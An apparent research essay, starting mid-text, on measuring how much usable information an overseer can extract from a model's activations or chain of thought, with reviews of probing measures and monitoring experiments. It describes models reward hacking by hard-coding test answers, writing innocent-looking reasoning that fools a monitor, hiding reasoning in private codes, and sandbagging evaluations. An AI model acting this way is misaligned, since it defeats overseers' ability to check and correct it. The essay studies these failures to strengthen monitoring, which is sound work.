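R therefore includes ignorance that has nothing to do with the source. Suppose the same two observers see a source unrelated to Y instead of a copy of it. The source carries 0 bits for both, but R is 0.531 bits because the overseer still cannot forecast 90%. A positive R shows that the overseer knows less than the model, but the overseer may not have missed anything in the source.

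A second repair is to give both observers the same loss without the source. Adding a constant forecast of 90% to the overseer's family reduces the overseer's loss without the source to 0.469 bits. Both observers then have 0.469 bits of usable information, so the gap is zero. Whenever the observers' losses without the source are equal, Δ equals R, and the gap depends only on how the observers use the source.

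It is harder to give two observers equal starting points when they have background information, B. The conditional usable information of Hewitt and colleagues does not solve this, because the observers can get different amounts of information from B. On GSM8k, B is the question, and the larger model could answer more than twice as many questions as the smaller one from B alone. Constant forecasts would not remove that difference, because each question has a different answer.

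One could add the larger model's unaided answers to B. If the smaller model can copy them, it starts with at least 32.3% accuracy. It might start higher if it can recognise some of the larger model's mistakes, and then the larger model would need the smaller one's answers too. Sharing answers makes the comparison fairer but changes what it measures, since an overseer without access to the larger model's unaided answers would start with lower accuracy.

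The third repair is to match the observers' general ability. In much of their theory, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues assume that both observers can get the same utility from the same material, apart from whatever the message hides. They also show what goes wrong when this assumption fails.

In their example, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the source is Y plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A capable observer guesses 1 whenever the source is above one half and is right 69% of the time, while a weak observer who can only guess 1 is right 50% of the time. This gap of about 19 percentage points exists even though nobody has hidden anything.

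This gap is a false alarm if the goal is to find hidden messages. They suggest repeating the measurement with several observers of different abilities, since a gap that persists for capable observers is stronger evidence of hiding. But the 19-point gap is a correct result if the goal is to find out what an overseer can learn, because the weak observer cannot use the noisy source. Replacing that observer with a more capable one would remove the limitation being measured.

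Testing a stand-in with the model's general ability therefore helps show why a fact is inaccessible. If the stand-in also fails to use the source, the overseer's lack of general ability cannot be the whole explanation. But the original question is what the real overseer can learn, so O has to stay fixed to that overseer. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues also allow for this and propose human auditors, or models that approximate human comprehension, as a stable point of reference.

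### What a measurement requires

All three repairs assume that someone can measure both observers' best performance. According to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, the tester must be able to capture the source, show it to each observer separately, and score the responses in a controlled setting without irreversible effects in the real world. A reasoning text usually meets these conditions, because developers can replay it to other models and run the resulting code in isolation.

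Any benefit from the source must also appear during the test. If a model reads something that affects its behaviour only weeks later, a test that ends today will show no gap. Finally, the tester needs correct answers to score against, as with any estimate of usable information.

The measured gap is too large if the overseer does worse than it could, and too small if the model does. The model may have a reason to do worse. Suppose the model can use 0.8 bits and the overseer 0.2, but the model deliberately answers badly and appears to use only 0.3. The measured gap is then 0.1 bits instead of 0.6. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, or sampling many answers and taking the best, to bring out more of each observer's ability.

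### Dependence on the question

The gap between two observers can be large for one target and zero for another, even when the source is the same. Suppose the model and the overseer can both see from an empty pedestal that a diamond is gone, but only the model can tell from the evidence which of four equally likely suspects took it. The gap is then zero for the question "Is the diamond gone?" and 2 bits for "Who took it?"

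Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of the larger Qwen model. One copy read intact reasoning for GSM8k and MMLU-Pro questions, while the other read a version in which the words were hard to understand but the numbers were unchanged. The researchers had inserted remarks about being evaluated into a random subset of the texts. They then asked each copy for the answer to the original question and, separately, whether the reasoning mentioned evaluation or testing. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version of the reasoning added:

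| Question | Intact reasoning | Obscured words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k: what is the answer? | 58.4 | 57.7 | 0.7 |
| GSM8k: does it mention evaluation? | 45.2 | 0.4 | 44.8 |
| MMLU-Pro: what is the answer? | 26.6 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro: does it mention evaluation? | 37.1 | 0.0 | 37.1 |

The second copy could find the answers from the numbers alone, but it needed the words to find the remarks. A tester who asked only for the answers would have concluded that the second copy could use almost everything in the reasoning.

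The choice of utility matters too, even when the target stays the same. In the example with the copied source, both observers can be right 90% of the time without the source by always guessing "1", and both are right every time with it. If utility is measured by accuracy, each gains 10 percentage points from the source and the negative gap disappears. Switching to accuracy does not fix the problem in general, as the GSM8k results show, because there the weaker model started from a lower accuracy.

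An overseer who finds no gap on ten questions may therefore still have a large one on an eleventh. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues recommend testing many questions, each based on a specific threat. Broad questions can also reveal gaps that narrow ones miss. If the overseer asks only whether a thief used one of the known methods, there will be no gap when both the model and the overseer can rule those methods out. Asking whether the diamond is still in the vault can reveal a gap even when the overseer cannot imagine how anyone might have taken it.

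## Whether the overseer can find the predictor

Usable information depends on the lowest loss that any predictor in the family V achieves, so a single good predictor is enough to make a source count as usable, even if nobody could pick it out from the rest of the family. Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy for limiting the time a predictor takes to run but not the time needed to find it. The best predictor may therefore be one that developers could reach only with infinite data or computation.

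### A fixed secret key

Suppose a model writes pages of English text, each equally likely to begin with "yes" or "no", and encrypts every page with the same 128-bit secret key. The source, X, is the encrypted page, and the target, Y, is the first word of the original page. The overseer has ordinary computers but not the key.

Let V contain every circuit with up to a million logic gates. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each performing a simple operation on bits, such as AND. Decrypting the start of a page with a standard cipher takes far fewer than a million gates, so for each of the 2^128 possible keys, V contains a circuit with that key built into its wiring. The circuit with the right key reads every page correctly, so the encrypted pages carry 1 bit of usable information about the first word, as the plain pages do, even though the overseer can only guess the word.

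Suppose the model draws a new random key for each page and then discards it. A circuit with one key built in can read only about one page in 2^128. If the cipher is secure against circuits of this size, no member of V does noticeably better than guessing, so the usable information is close to 0 bits, which is the right answer for this overseer. Shannon's measure gives about 1 bit in both cases, because only one key is likely to turn a whole encrypted page into readable English.

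The two results differ because the search for the best circuit happens at different times. Let L(f, k) be the average loss of circuit f on pages encrypted with key k, and let E_k be the average over all keys. Then

E_k [ inf over f in V of L(f, k) ] = 0 bits

inf over f in V of E_k [ L(f, k) ] ≈ 1 bit

The top line allows a different circuit for each key. The bottom line requires one circuit that works for keys nobody has drawn yet.

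A trained model resembles the fixed-key case. Its weights stay the same from one question to the next, so any private code in its activations or its reasoning stays the same too. If V contains a decoder for that code, the information counts as usable by the overseer under the definition, even if no one can find the decoder. In the diamond example, including the direct translator in V makes the activations usable but doesn't help the overseer tell the direct translator from the human simulator.

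Narrow families can avoid the problem. No linear classifier can decrypt a page, so the encrypted pages carry almost no usable information for linear classifiers, even with a fixed key. Training also reliably finds the best linear classifier. The definition is misleading when a family is broad enough to contain predictors that no available search would find.

### Non-uniform computation and computational entropy

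Complexity theorists call the family of circuits a non-uniform model of computation. A uniform algorithm is one program that handles inputs of every length. A non-uniform algorithm also receives a string, called advice, for each input length. The advice can be any string that is not too long, even if nobody can compute it. Choosing a separate circuit for each input length is equivalent to supplying advice.

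Finzi and colleagues' definitions of pseudorandom generators and one-way functions require security against attackers with advice. This security is possible because the advice is fixed before the random seed or input is chosen. The advice can contain useful facts about how a generator works, but not the seed it will use.

Banning advice would not help the overseer. A single program cannot contain a separate key for each of infinitely many input lengths, but one model has only one key, and a 128-bit key fits easily into an ordinary program.

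Cryptographers also define versions of entropy for limited observers. A source has at least k bits of HILL pseudoentropy, named after Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby, if no test in a given class can tell it apart from a source with k bits of true entropy. Yao pseudoentropy depends on how far efficient programs can compress the source's output and still restore it.

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has high HILL pseudoentropy and high time-bounded entropy when the seed is random. If the seed is fixed, the generator always produces the same string. A circuit with that string built in can recognise it, so the pseudoentropy drops to almost nothing. These measures treat a fixed key much as V-entropy does. Cryptographers avoid this problem by making keys random.

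An overseer could treat the model's private code as a random draw and add some labelled examples from the model to the source. A predictor would use those examples to make a forecast from a new message, and it would have to do well on average over the codes the model might have had. A secure cipher would provide almost no usable information, because no efficient procedure can learn to read it from examples. A code that swaps "true" and "false" for two nonsense words would provide 1 bit, since a few examples reveal which word is which. But this approach requires a probability for each possible code, and nobody knows how training distributes them.

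Finzi and colleagues also mention limiting the family to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network architecture. This excludes the circuit with the key if training cannot find it. The limit must also cover the number of attempts, because with enough random starting points, one would contain the key by luck.

### The cost of samples

Even when an overseer can search a family efficiently, the search uses labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound on how many are enough for the estimate to be close to the true value with high probability.

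Let N be the number of labelled examples and Î the estimate from searching V for the predictors with the lowest average loss on those examples. Suppose that log f[x](y) always lies between −B and B, measured in nats. Then for any δ below one half, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

|I_V(X → Y) − Î| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log probabilities, which measures how well the family can fit noise. To calculate it, one assigns +1 or −1 to each example by tossing a coin, finds the predictor whose log probabilities best match those signs, and averages the result over many sets of tosses. A family that can match random signs can also fit chance patterns in a particular sample. R_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The searches with and without the source each contribute 2R_N, which gives the factor of 4.

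The other term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. It grows with B because a single example can shift the average more when predictors can make more extreme forecasts. If B is 5, no predictor gives the true outcome a probability below e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

With B = 5 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds with 90% probability, and this term alone is about 2.45 nats for 100 examples and 0.245 nats for 10,000. A yes-or-no target has at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so with 100 examples the guarantee is uninformative for such a target. With 10,000, this term is still more than a third of that maximum, before adding R_N. Reducing it to a tenth of the maximum would take about 125,000 examples.

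For a yes-or-no target, log probabilities are never positive, so they cover only half the range that the theorem allows. With the same proof, the term is then half as large, and about 31,000 examples are enough. Estimates can also be much better than the guarantee. Xu and colleagues simulated sets of 7 to 20 variables, each with ten dimensions, whose dependencies formed a tree. In one simulation, their method recovered the tree from about 100 samples, even though its predictors did not match the true distributions.

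The bound accounts for the number of examples but assumes that the search finds the best predictor. For a family of K predictors, R_N is at most B√(2 ln K / N), which depends on K only through its logarithm. With one predictor for each 128-bit key, a million examples would bring the whole margin below 0.3 nats.

The secret key needs far fewer examples than that. Suppose a wrong key predicts the first word of a page correctly half the time. After 150 labelled pages, the chance that any wrong key still fits all the labels is about one in 4 million. The labels therefore identify the key, but a computer that tests a billion keys per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. No number of extra labels would shorten the search much, because the obstacle is computation.

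A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a source is useless. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with methods for removing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a dataset. These methods train one network to remove the attribute and a second, the attacker, to recover it. On three standard datasets, the resulting features protected the attribute from the kind of attacker used in training, but other kinds of network could usually recover more of it.

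### A key that is easy to find

Some fixed keys are easy to discover. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, describe a labelling rule based on parity. A secret string marks some of the positions in a row of random bits, and the label is 1 if the marked positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the row and the secret string are each 128 bits long. A small circuit with the string built in predicts every label, so the row carries 1 bit of usable information, as the encrypted page did. But each labelled row gives a linear equation in the 128 unknown bits of the string. With 128 independent equations, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the string in a few million steps. A sample of 138 random rows has a more than 99.9% chance of providing enough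 independent equations.

The cipher key and the parity string are the same length, and roughly the same number of labels identifies each. A laptop finds the parity string in a fraction of a second, whereas the cipher key is out of reach. Usable information is 1 bit in both cases. (The labels must be correct. If a random tenth of them are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and nobody knows a fast method that works for long strings.)

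Researchers have proposed several measures that account for how hard it is to learn a predictor as well as for its errors. A measure suited to overseers should give different results for the parity string and the cipher key.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats prediction as a problem of sending labels to a receiver who already has the sources. If the sender and receiver share a predictor, the number of bits needed to send each label is the predictor's log loss on that label. But the receiver doesn't start with the predictor, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

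They use two codes. With the variational code, the sender transmits the predictor's weights, with less precision for weights that matter less, and then the labels. With the online code, the sender never transmits the weights. Both sides agree in advance on a network, its random starting weights and a training procedure. The sender transmits a small block of labels without using any predictor, and both sides train on it. The sender then uses the trained predictor to encode the next block, both train again on everything so far, and so on. If there are C possible labels and the opening block contains t₁ of them, the total length is

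L = t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

where p_i is the predictor trained on the first i blocks. A predictor that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap to send.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and colleagues also studied. One task was to predict the part of speech of each word from 45 possible tags. In a control task, each distinct word received a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags work like a secret codebook, which a probe can learn only by memorising its entries. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

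| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Sending the tags without any predictor would take about 5.1 million bits. At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Across the ten probe designs at this layer, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight and a shorter code in none.

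The variational code was also shorter for the real tags, at 163 thousand bits compared with 267 thousand for the random ones. This method also removes unneeded neurons from the probe. Of the 1,000 neurons in each of the probe's last two layers, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov conclude from this agreement that learning from little data and learning with a small probe reflect the same property, the strength of the regularity in the data. The secret keys are a case where the two differ. Suppose the sender and receiver both have 10,000 encrypted pages and the program for the cipher. The shortest code that conveys the predictor and then the labels needs only the 128 bits of the key, because the receiver can use the key to read every label. A sender who lacks the key cannot construct this code. The labels still take 10,000 bits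 with the online code, because a realistic training procedure never learns to decrypt the pages.

If both sides learn by Gaussian elimination, the online code sends the parity string in at most 128 bits, the length of the secret string. A new row takes 1 bit if its label does not follow from the rows already sent, and no bits otherwise. At most 128 rows can have labels that do not follow from earlier ones.

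*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes and defines the stochastic complexity underlying them as the shortest code length achievable with models from a given class. Like usable information, this quantity depends on whether a good model exists, even if training wouldn't find it. The online code avoids this problem because it uses a specific learning method. In practice, a variational code would usually miss the cipher key too, since developers search for its weights by gradient descent, but the resulting code would then be much longer than the shortest one.

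### Surplus description length

Code length depends on the number of labels to send, so changing that number can reverse a comparison between two sources. Whitney and colleagues compare the raw row of bits from the parity example with a noisy copy of the label. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, each label takes 0.469 bits to send with the copy, however many examples the learner has seen. With the raw row, each label takes about 1 bit until the learner has recovered the secret string, and no bits after that.

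| Labels sent | Bits needed with the noisy copy | Bits needed with the raw row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 100 |
| 273 | 128 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 128 |

An evaluator with 100 labels would prefer the noisy copy, and one with 1,000 would prefer the raw row. Whitney and colleagues therefore ask for a tolerance, ε, which is the highest expected loss that counts as solving the task. Their ε sample complexity is the number of examples a learning algorithm needs to reach that loss. Surplus description length adds up how far the loss exceeds the tolerance along the way:

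SDL = Σ max(L_i − ε, 0)

where L_i is the expected loss on a new example after training on i examples.

With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, a learner needs about 130 examples to use the raw row, and the surplus description length is about 115 bits. Both measures are infinite for the noisy copy because it never reaches this tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, a learner who knows how often the copy is wrong can use it immediately. Setting a tolerance suits an overseer who has already decided how many errors are acceptable, and it avoids ranking two sources when neither is good enough yet.

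Both measures are infinite for the encrypted pages with any realistic learning algorithm, because the loss never falls much below 1 bit. But an algorithm that tried every key would need only about as many examples as the parity string requires. Both measures therefore depend on the algorithm the evaluator chooses, so that algorithm must match what the overseer could really do, just as the predictive family must.

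### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, replace the best predictor with an agent that learns from a particular dataset, d. The agent begins with a probability for each predictor it considers possible, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it sees labelled examples, and forecasts with the weighted average. The information the source gives the agent is

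I(X → Y | d) = H(Y | d) − H(Y | X, d)

Here H is the agent's expected loss when outcomes occur with their true frequencies. It measures the forecasts the agent makes after seeing the data, not the best forecasts in some family.

The information a source carries for an agent can be negative. In one of their examples, the agent wrongly believes that two unrelated variables tend to match. If each variable is a fair coin, the agent initially gives a match a probability of two thirds. Its expected loss is 1 bit without the source and 1.085 bits with it, so the source carries −0.085 bits of information for this agent. Labelled examples would gradually correct the belief.

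The same thing happens with real networks. Pimentel and Cotterell found that when labels were very scarce, probes trained on BERT's internal representations did worse than a simple forecast based on how common each tag was. With plentiful English data, representations from ALBERT, a related model, provided the most information. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, the agent's information approaches usable information as the number of labeled examples grows without limit.

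However, the definition ignores the computation needed to apply Bayes' rule. An agent that begins with equal probabilities for all 2^128 cipher keys would settle on the right one after roughly 128 labelled pages, about as quickly as it would find the parity string. No real agent could carry out that update. Probes trained by gradient descent would fail on the cipher, but the information measured with them would describe those probes, not the ideal agent.

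### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity as a companion to time-bounded entropy. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P* that minimises

program length + expected loss on the whole dataset

both in bits. The expected loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the length of P*, which measures how much structure the observer has to absorb to predict the data well. Random bits have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program already predicts them as well as possible.

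If the dataset is large enough, the formal definition wrongly counts the fixed cipher key as structure that the observer has extracted. Ignoring the length of the cipher program itself, a program with the key built in is 128 bits longer than one that guesses. With 100 labelled pages, the key saves at most 100 bits, so P* leaves it out. With 10,000 pages, it saves 10,000 bits, so P* includes it. Finzi and colleagues use a program with a stored key like this in their proof that epiplexity can grow without limit.

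The epiplexity paper says that its approach places a single limit on training and running time, which V-entropy does not. This is true of how the paper measures epiplexity. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, running it on M test tokens takes about 2NM, and the total must stay within T. But the formal definition counts training time toward the limit only if P* does the training itself, and a program that already contains the key doesn't need to train.

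To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues plot the loss during training and measure the area between this curve and its final level. For the parity string, learned by Gaussian elimination, the area is 128 bits. For the encrypted pages, the loss stays at 1 bit per page, so the area is zero and everything counts as entropy. The estimate therefore separates the two keys, although the definition it approximates does not. Finzi and colleagues call the argument behind this estimate heuristic. Their more rigorous method, in which a student network learns from data generated by a teacher, usually gives values several times smaller and takes 2 to 10 times as long.

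Epiplexity was meant for choosing training data, where a high value is often desirable. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation of it that developers can use as a training objective. An overseer would normally prefer low epiplexity, because if two sources leave the overseer equally uncertain about a fact, the one with lower epiplexity requires less learning.

### Missing labels

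Like usable information itself, all of these measures compare forecasts with the true value of Y, which the overseer lacks for the facts that matter most. An overseer with a reliable list of which predicted pictures concealed a theft would have little need to work out whether the activations reveal one.

Some facts come to light later. An overseer can check a forecast once its date arrives, and a hidden fault may eventually make a program crash. The overseer can therefore store the source, wait for the answer, and then calculate how much usable information the source contained. But the facts that come to light may not be typical.

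Suppose 10% of programs have a backdoor, half of these backdoors are clumsy, and users discover only the clumsy ones within a year. At the end of the year, the developer labels a program "backdoored" if someone has found a backdoor in it and "clean" otherwise. One source exposes every backdoor, and another exposes only the clumsy ones.

| Source | Bits about the one-year label | Bits about the truth |
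|---|---|---|
| Exposes every backdoor | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Exposes only clumsy backdoors | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Scoring the sources against the delayed labels ranks them in the wrong order. Each subtle backdoor that the better source exposes lowers its score, because the records list that program as clean. Waiting longer helps only if someone eventually finds the subtle backdoors, and a thief who permanently replaces the camera's picture may never be discovered.

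Another approach is to use questions that experts can answer and withhold the answers from a weaker overseer. Chess is a convenient case because engines play far better than people and can score any position. Finzi and colleagues used such scores to test what their chess models had learned. Researchers could ask a beginner who is winning, both before and after showing them a model's explanation, and compare the answers with the engine's score. The beginner stands in for a human overseeing a model with superior knowledge.

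However, the expert's mistakes become part of the target. Suppose the expert misjudges 10% of balanced yes-or-no questions in a consistent way. A source that perfectly predicts the expert's verdict will score 1 bit, while a source that always reveals the truth will score only 0.53 bits. This measure would therefore rank a human simulator above a direct translator. Expert labels also cannot cover facts that only the model could work out.

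Researchers can avoid both problems by planting the knowledge themselves, as with the backdoors used to calibrate V. They might train a secret into a model, such as a password or a hidden goal, and then test whether an overseer can discover it.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues did something similar with text. They inserted remarks about being evaluated into a model's reasoning, so they knew their labels were correct. But the remarks were ordinary sentences, and a model's own hidden knowledge may take a form that nobody would think to plant. Planted knowledge may also have little effect on what the model does, as in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

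A test with planted secrets can repeat the mistake of the fixed key if every model hides its secret in the same private code. An overseer who trains a decoder on some of the models will then read the others easily, but the result will not apply to a model with a different code. A probe trained on ELMo illustrates the risk, since it learned 96.3% of random tags by memorising examples. Researchers should therefore give each model a new secret and a new way of hiding it, and give the overseer only what would be available for a real model.

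If the secret is whether a model has a hidden goal, each independent label requires training another model. Suppose researchers train 20 models, half of them with a hidden goal, and the overseer classifies 18 correctly. The accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If the overseer's forecasts are calibrated, that range corresponds to about 0.1 to 0.9 bits of usable information.

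## How explanations, assistants and debate make information usable

Processing can make a source usable, as when someone decrypts a letter or gives a linear model the product of two coin tosses. AI systems can do this processing for the overseer. The model can write out its reasoning, AI assistants can work on parts of a question, and a rival model can point out errors. Each kind of help gives the overseer a new source, from which the overseer's predictive family, V, may extract facts it could not extract from the original.

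### What a chain of thought can add

Anwar and colleagues describe a language model's behaviour with four variables. The prompt, B, influences the chain of thought, Z, and both influence the output, A. The property a monitor has to predict, Y, depends only on the prompt and the output. In a coding task, Y could be whether the program cheats on its tests.

Suppose that two monitors have unlimited ability, and that only one of them sees the chain of thought as well as the prompt. As with activations, that monitor's advantage in accuracy is at most

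√(2 I(Y; Z | B))

where I(Y; Z | B) is the mutual information, in nats, that the chain of thought adds about the property.

The proof uses the fact that the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the total absolute difference between the probabilities in the two monitors' forecasts. Pinsker's inequality limits this total to √(2K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts. The average of K over all prompts and chains of thought is the mutual information.

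The first step can be tightened because probabilities add up to 1. Any probability the chain of thought adds to one value must come from the others, so no value can gain more than half of the total difference. This halves the limit, so 0.02 nats allow a gain of at most 10 percentage points instead of 20. A balanced yes-or-no question comes very close to the new limit, because raising accuracy from 50% to 60% takes just over 0.02 nats.

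A chain of thought can reveal a lot about the output without revealing the property. Anwar and colleagues split the information about the output into two parts:

I(A; Z | B) = I(Y; Z | B) + I(A; Z | Y, B)

The second part covers everything about the output except the property. Suppose a model decides at random whether to cheat and whether to indent its code with tabs or spaces, but its reasoning mentions only the indentation. The reasoning carries 1 bit of information about the output and 0 bits about cheating.

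If a model needs its chain of thought to solve a task, the left side must be positive, but the first term on the right can still be zero. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments in which monitoring failed under this condition.

### Two kinds of monitoring error

A real monitor usually does worse than an unlimited one. Anwar and colleagues model a real monitor as first predicting which outputs are likely to follow from the chain of thought, then judging whether those outputs have the property. The information gap measures errors in the first step, and the elicitation error measures errors in the second. Each is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the monitor's. If they are G and E nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2(G + E)) below the unlimited monitor's.

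Suppose a model cheats 90% of the time after writing a certain phrase, but a monitor that has never encountered the phrase expects cheating only half the time. Each such case adds 0.37 nats to the information gap. Another monitor might correctly expect the program to contain hard-coded answers but fail to classify this as cheating, which is an elicitation error.

The sum can overstate the problem, because the information gap includes every error in predicting the output, even those about variable names. The information gap also differs from the usable-information gap, which compares how well two observers predict the same target.

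Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the main problem for now, because current language models have little ability to hide reasoning in ordinary text. They attribute many known failures to it, such as monitors that accept misleading justifications or follow instructions planted in the text. If a model does use a private code, having the same model act as the monitor removes the information gap. The overseer can have the model continue from its own reasoning several times and judge the resulting outputs, rather than trust the model's opinion.

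Usable information suggests dividing the same shortfall differently, into information that no predictor in V can use and information that the best predictor in V can use but the current monitor cannot. A better prompt or more training can recover only the second kind, unless it also changes V.

### Less Shannon information but more usable information

An unlimited monitor never does worse with the output than with the reasoning. The output's advantage is large only if the reasoning leaves the output uncertain and the property depends on which of the remaining possible outputs the model produces.

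The order can reverse for a limited monitor. Suppose half of a model's programs cheat. A monitor reading the code recognises one in five of the cheating programs and never raises a false alarm. The chain of thought contains a plain statement of whether the model is going to cheat, but that statement turns out to be wrong one time in ten.

| Source | Shannon information about cheating | Usable information for the monitor |
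|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 bit | 0.11 bits |
| Chain of thought | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

The reasoning contains about half as much Shannon information as the program, but the monitor can use all of it.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference for two small models that run the same layers several times for each word they produce. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that saw only the reasoning. But this does not show that the actions contained information that the monitors could not use. It may be impossible, for example, to tell from an answer alone whether a hint influenced it.

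### Training a model to write informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tested whether training can keep reasoning informative. They used three tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating:

- **MBPP.** The model writes short Python programs. It sees two tests and earns a reward for passing them, so it can hard-code the expected results. A third, hidden test detects this.
- **BigMath.** The model answers difficult mathematics questions. The automatic grader accepts the right answer but also any negative number, and the prompt hints that negative answers earn more.
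- **Lean4.** The model translates mathematical statements into Lean 4, a formal language that a computer can check. It earns a reward if the translation compiles, even if the result is a trivial statement that has lost the original meaning.

The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family. The monitor, a model of the same size and family, read the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output. Some runs rewarded the model only for the task, while others also rewarded it when the monitor found no sign of cheating. A third set added a reward based on mutual information.

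For each prompt, the model wrote 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. The new reward compared how probable an output was after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all 16:

log π(a | z, b) − log [(1/16) Σ π(a | zₖ, b)]

Here π is the model's own probability, and the sum runs over the 16 chains of thought. The value is high when an output is likely given its own chain of thought but not given the others. It cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.77 nats. The researchers divided it by the output's length and capped the reward.

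For comparison, they also ran a version that rewarded the model when the monitor's verdict was correct. Unlike the mutual-information reward, this one requires labels showing which outputs involve cheating. The table gives percentages averaged over the last 100 training steps. The fourth column shows how often a monitor would be right if it always gave the verdict that was correct more often.

| Task | Rewards | Monitor accuracy | Always the commoner verdict | Cheating | Genuine success |
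|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 92.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 3.3 |
| MBPP | Task, monitor | 28.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | Task, monitor, mutual information | 88.9 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 71.2 |
| MBPP | Task, monitor, correct verdicts | 94.4 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 79.3 |
| BigMath | Task | 31.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.6 |
| BigMath | Task, monitor | 6.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 1.4 |
| BigMath | Task, monitor, mutual information | 94.3 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
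| BigMath | Task, monitor, correct verdicts | 94.4 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 25.6 |
| Lean4 | Task | 16.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 13.6 |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor | 0.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor, mutual information | 51.2 | 74.2 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor, correct verdicts | 80.8 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 31.9 |

On BigMath and Lean4, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning before a cheating output, even without a reward for deceiving the monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also identifies flawed task rewards as a cause of this problem. Rewarding the model for passing the monitor made the problem worse on all three tasks. Adding the mutual-information reward greatly reduced cheating and made the monitor much more accurate than it was with the monitor reward alone.

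However, much of the increase in accuracy may come from the fall in cheating. In 11 of the 12 rows, the monitor did worse than it would have by giving the same verdict every time. On BigMath with the mutual-information reward, 1.3% of outputs involved cheating and the monitor was wrong 5.7% of the time. At least 4.4% of its verdicts were therefore false alarms, but it could have caught all of the cheating or none of it. To calculate the usable information in its verdicts, we need to know how often it flagged cheating outputs and how often it flagged honest ones.

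Separate ratings provide some evidence that the reasoning became more informative. Another language model rated how completely each chain of thought explained its output, on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the mutual-information reward to the monitor reward raised the average rating from 1.7 to 2.6 on MBPP and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean4. On BigMath, the average was already 3.3 and barely changed.

The researchers found broadly similar patterns on MBPP with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment on Lean4 with Gemma-4-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model. It ended up cheating 18% of the time with the mutual-information reward, compared with 83% with the task reward alone and 98% with the task and monitor rewards.

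The results on Lean4 were weaker than on the other two tasks. The monitor was 81% accurate with the reward for correct verdicts and 51% accurate with the mutual-information reward, even though the mutual-information reward produced about three times as much estimated mutual information. One possible reason is that the model often drafted its translation in the chain of thought. The complete output appeared there in 53% of cases, compared with none for a model trained on genuine success. A draft makes the output easy to predict, but the monitor still has to judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the original. Deleting the copied passages hardly changed the monitor's accuracy.

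### Mutual information and private codes

The reward uses the model's own probabilities to estimate Shannon information rather than usable information. A model that writes its reasoning in a private code can therefore earn the full reward, as long as the model itself can read the code.

Anwar and colleagues created an incentive for this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations such as 32u + 4 = 3,044 correctly while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the mutual-information reward, the model learned to leave out steps. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%.

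With the mutual-information reward, the five runs had different results. In one, the model stopped fooling the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it left out fewer steps but sometimes included errors that it did not use in its answers. In the last run, the reasoning became very obscure and had by far the highest estimated mutual information, but the monitor rejected most of it. The model also lost most of its ability to solve the equations, so it had not found a code that worked well. The monitor in that run had instructions to accept reasoning that looked incomplete, which made the test of hiding stricter.

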